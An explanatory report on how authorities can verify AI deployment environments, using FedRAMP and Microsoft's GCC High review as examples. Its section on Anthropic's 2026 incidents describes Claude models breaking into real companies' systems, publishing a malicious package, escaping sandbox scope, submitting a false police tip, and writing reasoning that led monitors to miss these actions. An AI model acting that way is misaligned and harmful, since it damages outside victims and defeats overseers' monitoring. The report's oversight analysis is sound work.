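# Certifying and continuously verifying AI deployment environments for regulators

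## What an authority has to check

A deployment environment is the set of machines, networks, accounts and permissions in which an AI system runs. It largely determines what the system's output can affect. A model that can only return text to a user has fewer ways to do damage than the same model with a company's email account, a cloud subscription and write access to the company's records. Operators therefore restrict the environment as well as the model, and some tell an authority that they have done so. Such a statement, called a declared limit, might be that the system has no internet access, can use only a certain number of processors, or has credentials that allow reading but not writing.

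The authority, which might be a regulator or a government department that wants to buy the service, starts with a written claim about machines it has never seen. The claim can be wrong even when nobody is lying. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into real outside systems from test environments that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A claim that is correct when made may also stop being true within six months.

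The running example is an AI agent service, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it carry out tasks, such as running code or looking up records. Its operator rents machines from a cloud company and declares three limits. Outbound network connections, which are those started from inside the environment, may go only to the model's interface, the address where the agent's software sends prompts and receives answers. The service may use at most 64 processors. It may have read-only access to one database.

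Anthropic offers customers a sandbox, a closed-off machine for running an agent's code, with two network modes. The "limited" mode allows access only to hosts on a list, while the "unrestricted" mode allows access to nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments that customers create through the programming interface default to unrestricted networking, while sandboxes from the company's Claude Studio default to limited. Two operators could therefore both report truthfully that their agent "runs in a sandbox" when one agent can reach nearly any host and the other can reach only those on a list.

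### How a limit takes effect

Firewall rules limit outbound traffic by listing the connections a machine may make. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the operator would use a security group, a virtual firewall in which each outbound rule specifies a destination, a protocol and a range of ports (numbered channels on the receiving machine). The default outbound rule allows all traffic, so the operator has to replace it with one that allows traffic only to the model's interface. Even then, security groups do not filter traffic to some Amazon services, including its time service and its name service, which turns web names into numerical addresses. A program can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. Without some further control, the claim that a machine connects "only to the model's own interface" is not quite true, even if the operator has set the machine up correctly.

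The cloud company enforces a quota on processors. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a request to start a machine fails if it would take the customer over the limit. The quota counts virtual processors, the units in which cloud companies rent out computing capacity. With a quota of 64, the operator could run eight machines of eight processors each, and a ninth would not start.

Access to the database depends on a credential, a key that the agent's software sends with its commands. The database checks what that credential allows. With a read-only credential, the agent can fetch a customer's record, but the database returns an error if the agent tries to change or delete it. The credential does not limit how many records the agent can fetch.

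Cloud spending caps limit less than they appear to. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that covers one service within one project. When estimated costs pass the cap, new requests to that service stop after some delay, but compute and storage that are already running continue and keep costing money. The service resumes automatically at the start of the next month. An administrator can also lift the cap early, after which it will not trigger again that month unless somebody raises the amount. Google Cloud also offers budgets that only send alerts, so an authority told of "a monthly budget" won't know whether it stops anything until it asks which kind it is.

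### Five questions

The authority can put the same five questions to each of the operator's three declarations, and to any method that promises to check them.

1. Does the configuration match the declaration?
2. Does the limit stop what it should stop?
3. Does it stay in force between checks?
4. Does the check cover every machine, account and copy that the system can use?
5. Who produces the evidence, and could they falsify it?

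A configuration check compares the configuration with the operator's declaration, while an effectiveness test determines whether the forbidden action actually fails. An environment can pass the first and fail the second, but people confuse them because a rule in a settings file looks like a fact about the network. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, an operator can write a rule that blocks outbound traffic, and Kubernetes will accept it, but a separate piece of software, the network plugin, does the blocking. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states that a rule has no effect without a component that implements it. Without one, an inspector would find the declared rule in place while the traffic it was meant to block still went through.

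Even a plugin that enforces the rules leaves gaps. A rule that denies everything is guaranteed to block only three common protocols, and the handling of others varies by plugin. A program that starts before the plugin has processed a new rule may run unprotected for a time, and Kubernetes' own interface does not show when the processing has finished.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that reviews cloud services before federal agencies use them, bases its assessments on both whether a security measure is configured, which it calls "verification", and whether it works, which it calls "validation". In the firewall example in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the provider first shows that the blocking rules are in place, preferably by letting assessors see how the configuration gets from its source to the machines. The provider then shows that the firewall is blocking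 traffic, for instance with figures for what it stopped and what it let through. Assessors must examine the measures themselves at a technical level and may not rely solely on documents or screenshots. FedRAMP says assessors can use documentation to decide what to inspect, but that it "cannot prove that a measure exists or works".

Figures for blocked traffic are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only the connections that were attempted. An assessor can test the agent service more directly by trying to connect from the agent's machine to a forbidden address, start a machine that would bring the total to 65 processors or more, and change a dummy record in the database. All three attempts should fail. But a failed connection to one address over one protocol reveals little about other routes, so the assessor also needs the configuration to know which routes to try.

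To establish whether the limit stays in force, an authority has to check for drift, a difference that has arisen between the declared configuration and the running one. FedRAMP (2026) lists changes to configurations, software, privileges and running processes among the common forms of drift. A familiar case is an engineer who opens the firewall to fix a fault and forgets to close it. Drift can also occur without anyone at the operator changing anything. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* notes that Amazon raises processor quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows, so a quota that stood at 64 in March may be higher in September.

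Processor quotas also show why coverage matters. AWS sets a separate quota for each account, region (a geographical group of data centres) and family of machines. An operator with two accounts, each active in two regions, could run 256 ordinary processors with all four quotas set at 64, and its machines with graphics chips would count against other quotas. The outbound rule has the same weakness. Kubernetes rules apply within a namespace, a named partition of the system, and all traffic is allowed in a namespace without any rules. If engineers keep a second copy of the agent in such a namespace for testing, the declared limit does not apply to it.

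An agent's tools can also fall outside a limit. Anthropic notes that when a customer hosts the environment, it does not restrict the agent's web search and web fetch tools, and the customer has to set a separate list of domains for them. If the model provider's servers do the fetching, the agent can read the web through the one connection the firewall permits.

A check's assessment scope is the list of machines, services and accounts it covers. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the provider draws up this list, which must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For outside services that it relies on but does not fully include, the provider documents how and why it uses them and what it does to reduce the risk. Defining the scope by customer data is sensible for protecting that data, but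 it fits an AI agent less well, because a test copy of the agent that holds no customer data could fall outside the scope and still be able to do everything the production copy can.

Unless the law lets the authority send in its own people, most of the evidence comes from the operator or from someone the operator pays. FedRAMP is a fairly typical example. The provider supplies the proof of configuration and of effectiveness, and FedRAMP describes the independent assessor as a firm that the provider contracts. The programme's own staff can do the assessment, but FedRAMP calls this "extremely rare". The provider also places the assessor's findings in the file that agencies read, and the assessor then has to confirm that their meaning hasn't changed.

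How much this matters depends on whether the operator is honest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production. It then rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model or the software around it. The mechanisms proved ready only against a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium capability. Restricting and isolating an agent's tools, the mechanism closest to the limits in the example, was rated adequate against two of the twelve adversaries. No mechanism was rated adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These are one researcher's ratings, so the counts are rough. It is hard to dispute, though, that the mechanisms are weaker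 against a dishonest operator, because an operator that controls the machines also controls most of what an outsider can see of them.

### Certificates and monitoring

A certificate records a judgement made on a particular date, while monitoring provides evidence over time. FedRAMP requires most certified providers to undergo an independent assessment at least once a year. An assessor who tests the agent service on 1 March can report that attempts to make a connection, start an extra machine and change a record all failed that day. On 1 September, the authority is relying on the operator to have made no important changes since then, or to have reported any it made. With monitoring, software repeatedly records the firewall rules, processor count and database permissions, and the time between readings limits how long a lasting change can go unrecorded. Monitoring may still miss a change that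 somebody makes and reverses between two readings.

"Continuous" monitoring is usually not literally continuous. FedRAMP prefers "persistently", which it defines as repeating in cycles that may be irregular and may include gaps, and says this is roughly what federal security policies have meant when they misused "continuous". The annual visit is still useful because a human assessor can ask an engineer why an odd exception exists and then test the explanation, which a program comparing settings against a list will not do. If the operator's own software produces the monitoring data, frequent readings do not help rule out falsification.

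### Four methods

Authorization by a government programme is the oldest method considered here. An operator submits evidence, an independent assessor examines it, and officials decide whether agencies may rely on the service. FedRAMP runs two versions. It describes the older one, Rev5, as based mainly on documented plans, and it bases the newer one, 20x, mainly on measured outcomes.

An audit of infrastructure code starts before any machine is running. Many operators describe their machines, networks and permissions in text files, known as infrastructure as code, and software builds the environment from them. An auditor or a program can search those files for mistakes. For example, the monitoring company Datadog publishes a rule that flags any file that lets a machine send traffic to any internet address over any protocol. The audit shows what the operator intended to build, which may differ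 from what is running.

In continuous compliance monitoring, software repeatedly queries the running environment and compares the answers with the declared configuration. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires providers under 20x to keep showing that they repeatedly review the limits on outbound traffic, what each user and device can access, and drift. Providers must also keep showing that they can generate an up-to-date inventory automatically from authoritative sources. This helps with coverage because a forgotten test machine is more likely to appear in the cloud company's records than on a list kept by hand.

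In remote attestation, special hardware in a distant machine signs a report of what software the machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a scheme in which a verifier compares that report with reference values, the approved fingerprints of known software, and passes the result to whoever has to decide whether to trust the machine. The authority then depends less on the operator's word and more on the hardware maker and whoever approved the fingerprints.

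Birkholz and colleagues write of showing that a system is in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and all four methods likewise depend on how "good" is defined. An environment can satisfy every declared limit and still host a harmful system. Suppose the agent service passes every check because it reaches only the model's interface, stays under 64 processors and cannot alter any record. It can still read one patient's file and recite it to another, or write fraudulent letters for a user who asks for them, since neither requires a forbidden connection or extra processors. The checks cover only the environment, so judging whether the system is safe to run there takes other evidence, such as tests of how the model behaves.

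## Claude's test environments: a declared limit that was not in force

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the "flag", from another machine on the network. Outside companies build some of the exercises and help run them. In several built by one of these companies, Irregular, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

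Anthropic made this statement to its models, not to a regulator, but an operator might well declare the same kind of limit to a regulator. Anthropic believed the limit was in force.

### How the opening came to light

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began only after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test environment. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic started reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests, found signs of internet access and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. They occurred in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, where a run is a single attempt by a model at an exercise. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

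In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

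In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set of runs that its earlier search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, along with the results of a much wider search. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

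The oldest of the three incidents found in July dated from April, so the internet access had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. A regulator that relied on complaints from victims would not have learned of the incidents.

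The missed runs also show how hard it is to set the scope of an assessment after a failure. The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic attributes the missed runs to its reliance on an AI agent to search many records quickly. But any list of environments that might be online depends on someone's understanding of which ones are, and in July that understanding had just proved wrong. The later search had a better starting point because it used traces of actual connections.

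### Who believed the limit, and on what evidence

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment. The environment belonged to Irregular, so Anthropic was relying on its understanding of how that company had set up its machines. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, though it did not say in its July account what each thought the other had arranged. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the rest it generally had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

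Anthropic's position towards Irregular was therefore much like a regulator's towards an operator. It had a statement about machines it did not run, and it passed this on to its models as fact.

A simple effectiveness test, such as trying to reach an outside address before each run, might have exposed the error. Anthropic lists "careful validation of all internet access paths" among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, which implies that neither company had done it carefully enough. Checking all paths matters because the machine in the Opus 4.7 case had a direct connection, but Mythos 5 reached the internet by a less direct route through the exercise. A tester who tried one connection from the machine where Mythos 5 started might have seen it fail and approved the environment.

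The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so live monitoring would have had time to work. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published the malicious package at about the 1,400th. An alarm on the first outside connection would have let a person end the run long before the package was published.

The transcripts also contained ample evidence of a real system. Anthropic later showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

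A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the written reasoning removed, the figure rose to about 50%. However, removing the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's run, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Network logs are less vulnerable to this problem because they record connections to outside addresses regardless of what the model writes.

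### Absent limits and defeated limits

In the Irregular environments, the declared limit was not in force. By contrast, the environment in the July 2026 incident that OpenAI reported would have passed a configuration check, because it gave the models no direct internet access. But the models used a previously unknown software flaw to defeat the isolation and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

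The difference determines which checks are worth running. An inspector with no special skill can find an absent limit by reading the right settings or trying the forbidden connection. If a limit is in place but has an undiscovered flaw, the settings look correct and the connection attempt fails, so neither check reveals the flaw. To look for it, the authority would need skilled people or a capable model to try to break out, and even then a failed attempt proves only that those testers did not find a way.

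Monitoring can help with both because it can detect the forbidden connection or the behaviour that comes before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Harm can occur even when no limit fails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately switched on internet access for its own cybersecurity exercise with Mythos 5, and an inspector would have found the environment as its operator described it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

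### The changes of August 2026

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows.

Cybersecurity tests now run offline by default, in a sandbox whose only permitted outside connection goes to the model's interface. The operator of the agent service in the running example declares the same outbound limit. Partners should verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before a run, they should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. This report calls these two steps a configuration check and an effectiveness test. Because the tester is as capable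 as the system the sandbox has to contain, the exercise has some chance of finding a limit that the model could defeat.

Anthropic also changed what it tells the models. Prompts should state which systems are in scope and phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment. If the connection turns out to be open, the model then has an instruction that still applies instead of the false statement it had before. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test, and should alert a person and end the run if the model leaves the agreed scope. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that sorts actions into permitted and suspect ones and can block an attempted escape before the command runs.

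There are now several layers of safeguards instead of one, and each can catch some of what the others miss. One evaluation can consist of thousands of runs, so a check at the start can't detect a setting that changes halfway through. Drift detection or the live monitor has to catch that change. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the first three incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test, because the company built the monitors after those incidents had come to light.

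The rule about verifying the configuration is also incomplete for a regulator's purposes. It does not specify who should do the verifying or require a record of which machines they examined and what they found, so a partner could comply fully and still have no evidence to show an inspector six months later.

Anthropic's own environments also had problems. The company ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models and found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of". None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox, and the company found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic was still fixing the misconfigurations at the end of August. It did not say how many there were, but they make it hard to treat the July incidents as one partner's lapse.

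The offline default applied to cybersecurity tests, but other kinds of test still used the live internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact.

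On 18 July, during a test on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to send an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but did not rule out submitting forms. These restrictions existed only in the prompt, so a check of the firewall or the credentials would have revealed nothing about them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) notes that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip.

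Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An outsider could check fairly easily whether access is off, by looking for open connections and trying to use them. It would be much harder to judge whether the monitoring is reliable enough to justify restoring access.

### Two accounts of the cause

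In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. On this account, people had given the models false information and an open connection. The prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the flag, and the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

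By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. On 9 September, it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said. It now attributed the models' conduct to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

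The evidence for this revision comes largely from reruns in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that a machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. During the incident, Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

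Anthropic acknowledges that edited transcripts cannot fully reproduce the original situation, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, the results make it hard to maintain that the models were simply misinformed. A narrower version of the operational account still holds. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and nothing in the reruns contradicts that. The open connection let the models reach outside systems, but their own behaviour explains what they did there. That behaviour makes an undetected gap in the environment more dangerous, which strengthens the case for authorities to check often.

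Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but an authority that ended its review in early August would have missed one of the four incidents and relied on an explanation of the cause that Anthropic dropped within six weeks. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks, extendable, and METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

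When the findings appear, they may come without much of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. If similar terms govern the incident review, an authority could read METR's verdict on the test environments without seeing the logs and settings that support it.

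## Microsoft GCC High: authorization by documents and hired assessors

US federal agencies also depend on computers that other companies run, and since 2011 FedRAMP has given them a formal procedure for deciding whether to use those computers. FedRAMP is replacing the older, document-based version of this procedure, Rev5, with 20x and will accept no Rev5 submissions after 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027*. But Rev5 has the longer record, which includes an unusually well-documented review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of email and other Office services for sensitive government data.

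### From control catalogue to monthly scans

The process starts from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, or "controls", published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, one control requires an organisation to restrict where information can flow, and another requires it to give each account no more access than it needs. Ross and Pillitteri drew up three baselines for NIST, ready-made selections of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The moderate baseline under Rev5 has 323 controls, according to *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, a guide for agencies that use a government cloud platform.

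The provider then writes a system security plan, which describes the service, its boundary and how it meets each control. An independent assessor tests whether the controls work as described, checks the vulnerability scans (automated searches for known flaws) and tries to break in. FedRAMP tells providers to freeze development of the service during the assessment. The assessor then reports the risks it found and makes a recommendation, and the provider sets a schedule for fixing those risks.

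An official at a federal agency reads the file and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. FedRAMP's *Authorization* explains that the agency can ask for more tests, for instance if the assessor failed to check that the service encrypts data in transit. An official who accepts the risk signs a letter called an authority to operate. FedRAMP reviews the file only after that. In this review, which it calls "cursory", it checks that the documents are complete and list the known weaknesses correctly.

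After FedRAMP certifies the service, the provider uploads an updated list of open weaknesses, an inventory and scan reports every month between annual assessments. Agencies get the raw scan files only if their agreements require them, according to FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview*.

An authorization means that one agency has judged the risk acceptable for its own use and that FedRAMP has found the file good enough for other agencies to work from. That is probably less than many buyers assume. FedRAMP says explicitly that the first agency does not accept the risk for the whole government. Each later agency has to review the file, sign its own letter and follow the monthly reports, and it bears the risk of its own decision.

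### Five years without the diagrams

Most of what outsiders know about the GCC High review comes from an investigation that the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published in March 2026. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High first. Microsoft had hired an assessor, and the department had done its own evaluation. Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The file reached FedRAMP that April.

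FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted and decrypted. Microsoft said drawing them for every service in GCC High was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption happen. The reviewers supplied a template, but the diagrams they got back still lacked the detail they wanted. One former reviewer said the team "never got past Exchange."

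John Bergin, who handled the talks for Microsoft, blamed FedRAMP, saying it had no standard for such diagrams, so something was always missing. But members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail, which weakens his explanation. Two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are partly built on decades-old code. Microsoft may therefore have been unable to produce the diagrams rather than unwilling, which would hardly be more reassuring.

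In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the talks. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but Conrad wrote that they still lacked "visibility into the security gaps". Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted an authorization.

Much of the pressure that followed came from inside the government. That December, the two sides met at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department, and Rogers agreed. Military contractors had also bought GCC High, which Microsoft marketed as meeting FedRAMP's requirements, and some now feared for their contracts. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. In April 2024, Wakeman (2024) wrote in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government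 (GCC High)*, a Microsoft blog post, that the service had "completed multiple FedRAMP High impact level audits". A buyer could easily have taken this to mean that FedRAMP had approved the service, but approval was still eight months away.

FedRAMP's new permanent director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and tried to examine other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still favoured authorization with conditions, because a refusal would affect agencies already using the service. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024. It listed the deficiencies in a cover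 report, noted that the service carried unknown risks, and advised agencies to review the file carefully and put any questions to Microsoft.

In Microsoft's public reply, *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the technical review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer also correctly pointed out that FedRAMP authorizations normally leave some open items for the provider to fix under continuing oversight. But those items can only cover weaknesses that somebody has found, and the reviewers had not been able to examine most of GCC High.

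### Assessors paid by the company they assess

Two firms assessed GCC High for Microsoft, first Coalfire and later Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both admitted to FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. They did so through a confidential channel, which FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to use for criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in an official report. The reviewer said both firms recommended the product anyway.

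Kratos denies that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and it does not regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel. Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft says it knew of no back channel and was open enough that none was needed. GSA did not answer questions about the channel. It said an assessor should state problems in a formal finding, and that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest "for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual performance expectations".

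The account of what the two firms said in private comes from one unnamed person, so it is weaker than the parts of the story that rest on documents. The evidence that the private channel existed is stronger, because several people who had worked with or for FedRAMP described it. The channel is hard to reconcile with GSA's position, since FedRAMP would have had little use for it if it had trusted assessors to put everything in their reports. The channel also helped only FedRAMP, because an agency official who read the file would have seen the recommendation without the doubts.

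Bergin reasonably objected that FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors, so if it distrusts their answers, it should take that up with them. FedRAMP did put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training. Even after such discipline, the company being assessed still pays the assessor. A former GSA official, speaking to ProPublica in 2025, compared this arrangement to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector.

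An AI regulator could choose the assessor itself and bill the operator. Under that arrangement, the assessor could have reported that Microsoft's diagrams were missing without risk of losing a client, though Microsoft would still not have produced them.

### Approval after the service had spread

FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High during the review, and each had understandable reasons to adopt it and keep using it. The Justice Department saw the cloud as an improvement on the government's old data centres, and withdrawing a service that a whole department uses is expensive and technically difficult. But by late 2024, the agencies' separate decisions had left FedRAMP's reviewers feeling that they could not refuse authorization. Rogers, who had pressed FedRAMP to finish the review, joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says her hiring had nothing to do with the decisions on GCC High.

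The same thing could happen with the AI agent service if hospitals or ministries came to depend on it before the regulator finished its review. Banning any use before approval would prevent this, but it would also have kept the Justice Department off GCC High for almost five years. A compromise would be a provisional approval that expires on a fixed date unless the operator supplies the missing evidence. This would work only if the regulator were willing to let the approval expire.

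### Two dozen reviewers

ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had cut its staff and funds. GSA replied that the programme now has stronger oversight and accountability. In a July 2026 post, however, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman wrote that the programme needed experienced technologists and that federal hiring was "terribly broken" (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*). GSA suspended him because he also criticised the hiring preference for veterans in the post, and reinstated him in late August.

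A lack of staff explains only part of the GCC High outcome. The 480 hours that FedRAMP spent before October 2023 equal about twelve weeks of one person's work, spread over more than three years, but a larger team would have waited for the same diagrams. FedRAMP's more serious mistake was arguably keeping the application open for so long while use of the service spread.

Staffing matters more after approval. A 2024 White House memorandum said FedRAMP must be an expert programme that can "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. Agencies often lack the staff to make that difficult judgement.

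The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at eight cloud systems in four agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of them. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the provider's reports for one system, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had no evidence that it collected activity logs for either of its two systems. Eight systems are too few to generalise from, but GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) also found gaps in how four other agencies, including GSA, had carried out the authorization process.

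### What authorization missed

In 2023 Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, Microsoft's cheaper government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized. They stole data and emails from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials. NIST notes that its baselines do not address "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with the resources to keep trying, and that organisations facing them probably need additional controls. A service could meet every control in its baseline and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence agency, so the break-in does not prove that an assessor had overlooked a broken control.

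Microsoft's use of engineers in China is stronger evidence against relying on documents. For years, Microsoft had foreign engineers, some of them in China, help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. "Digital escorts", US staff with security clearances, supervised them but often lacked the expertise to do it properly. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to the department in February 2025. Microsoft wrote that "non-screened personnel" would receive escorted access, but did not mention that some of them were foreigners working abroad. The department's IT agency accepted the plan.

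Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High, although the Justice Department barred non-citizens from helping to maintain the department's systems. According to one employee, Justice officials learned of the arrangement from the press. Microsoft acknowledges that it did not mention foreign engineers in the GCC High security plan, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reported that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation.

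Everything in the Defense Department plan may have been true. Kratos said its work determines whether "security controls are documented accurately", and the description of escorted access could meet that standard. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called the situation a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". The operator of the agent service could likewise truthfully write that it restricts outbound traffic, but leave out that a contractor's maintenance account can lift the restriction at any time.

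### The penalty for a false claim

A provider that lies to the government risks losing its authorization and being sued under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Recklessness about the truth counts as knowledge. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2021 the Justice Department said it would use the act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

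The defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle such a case. According to the Justice Department's announcement, the company had scored its own security controls at 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its own figure. It had also let an outside firm host its email without making sure the firm met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline.

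Individuals can face criminal charges as well. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting company Accenture for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform. Prosecutors say she hid deficiencies from the assessors and told colleagues to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

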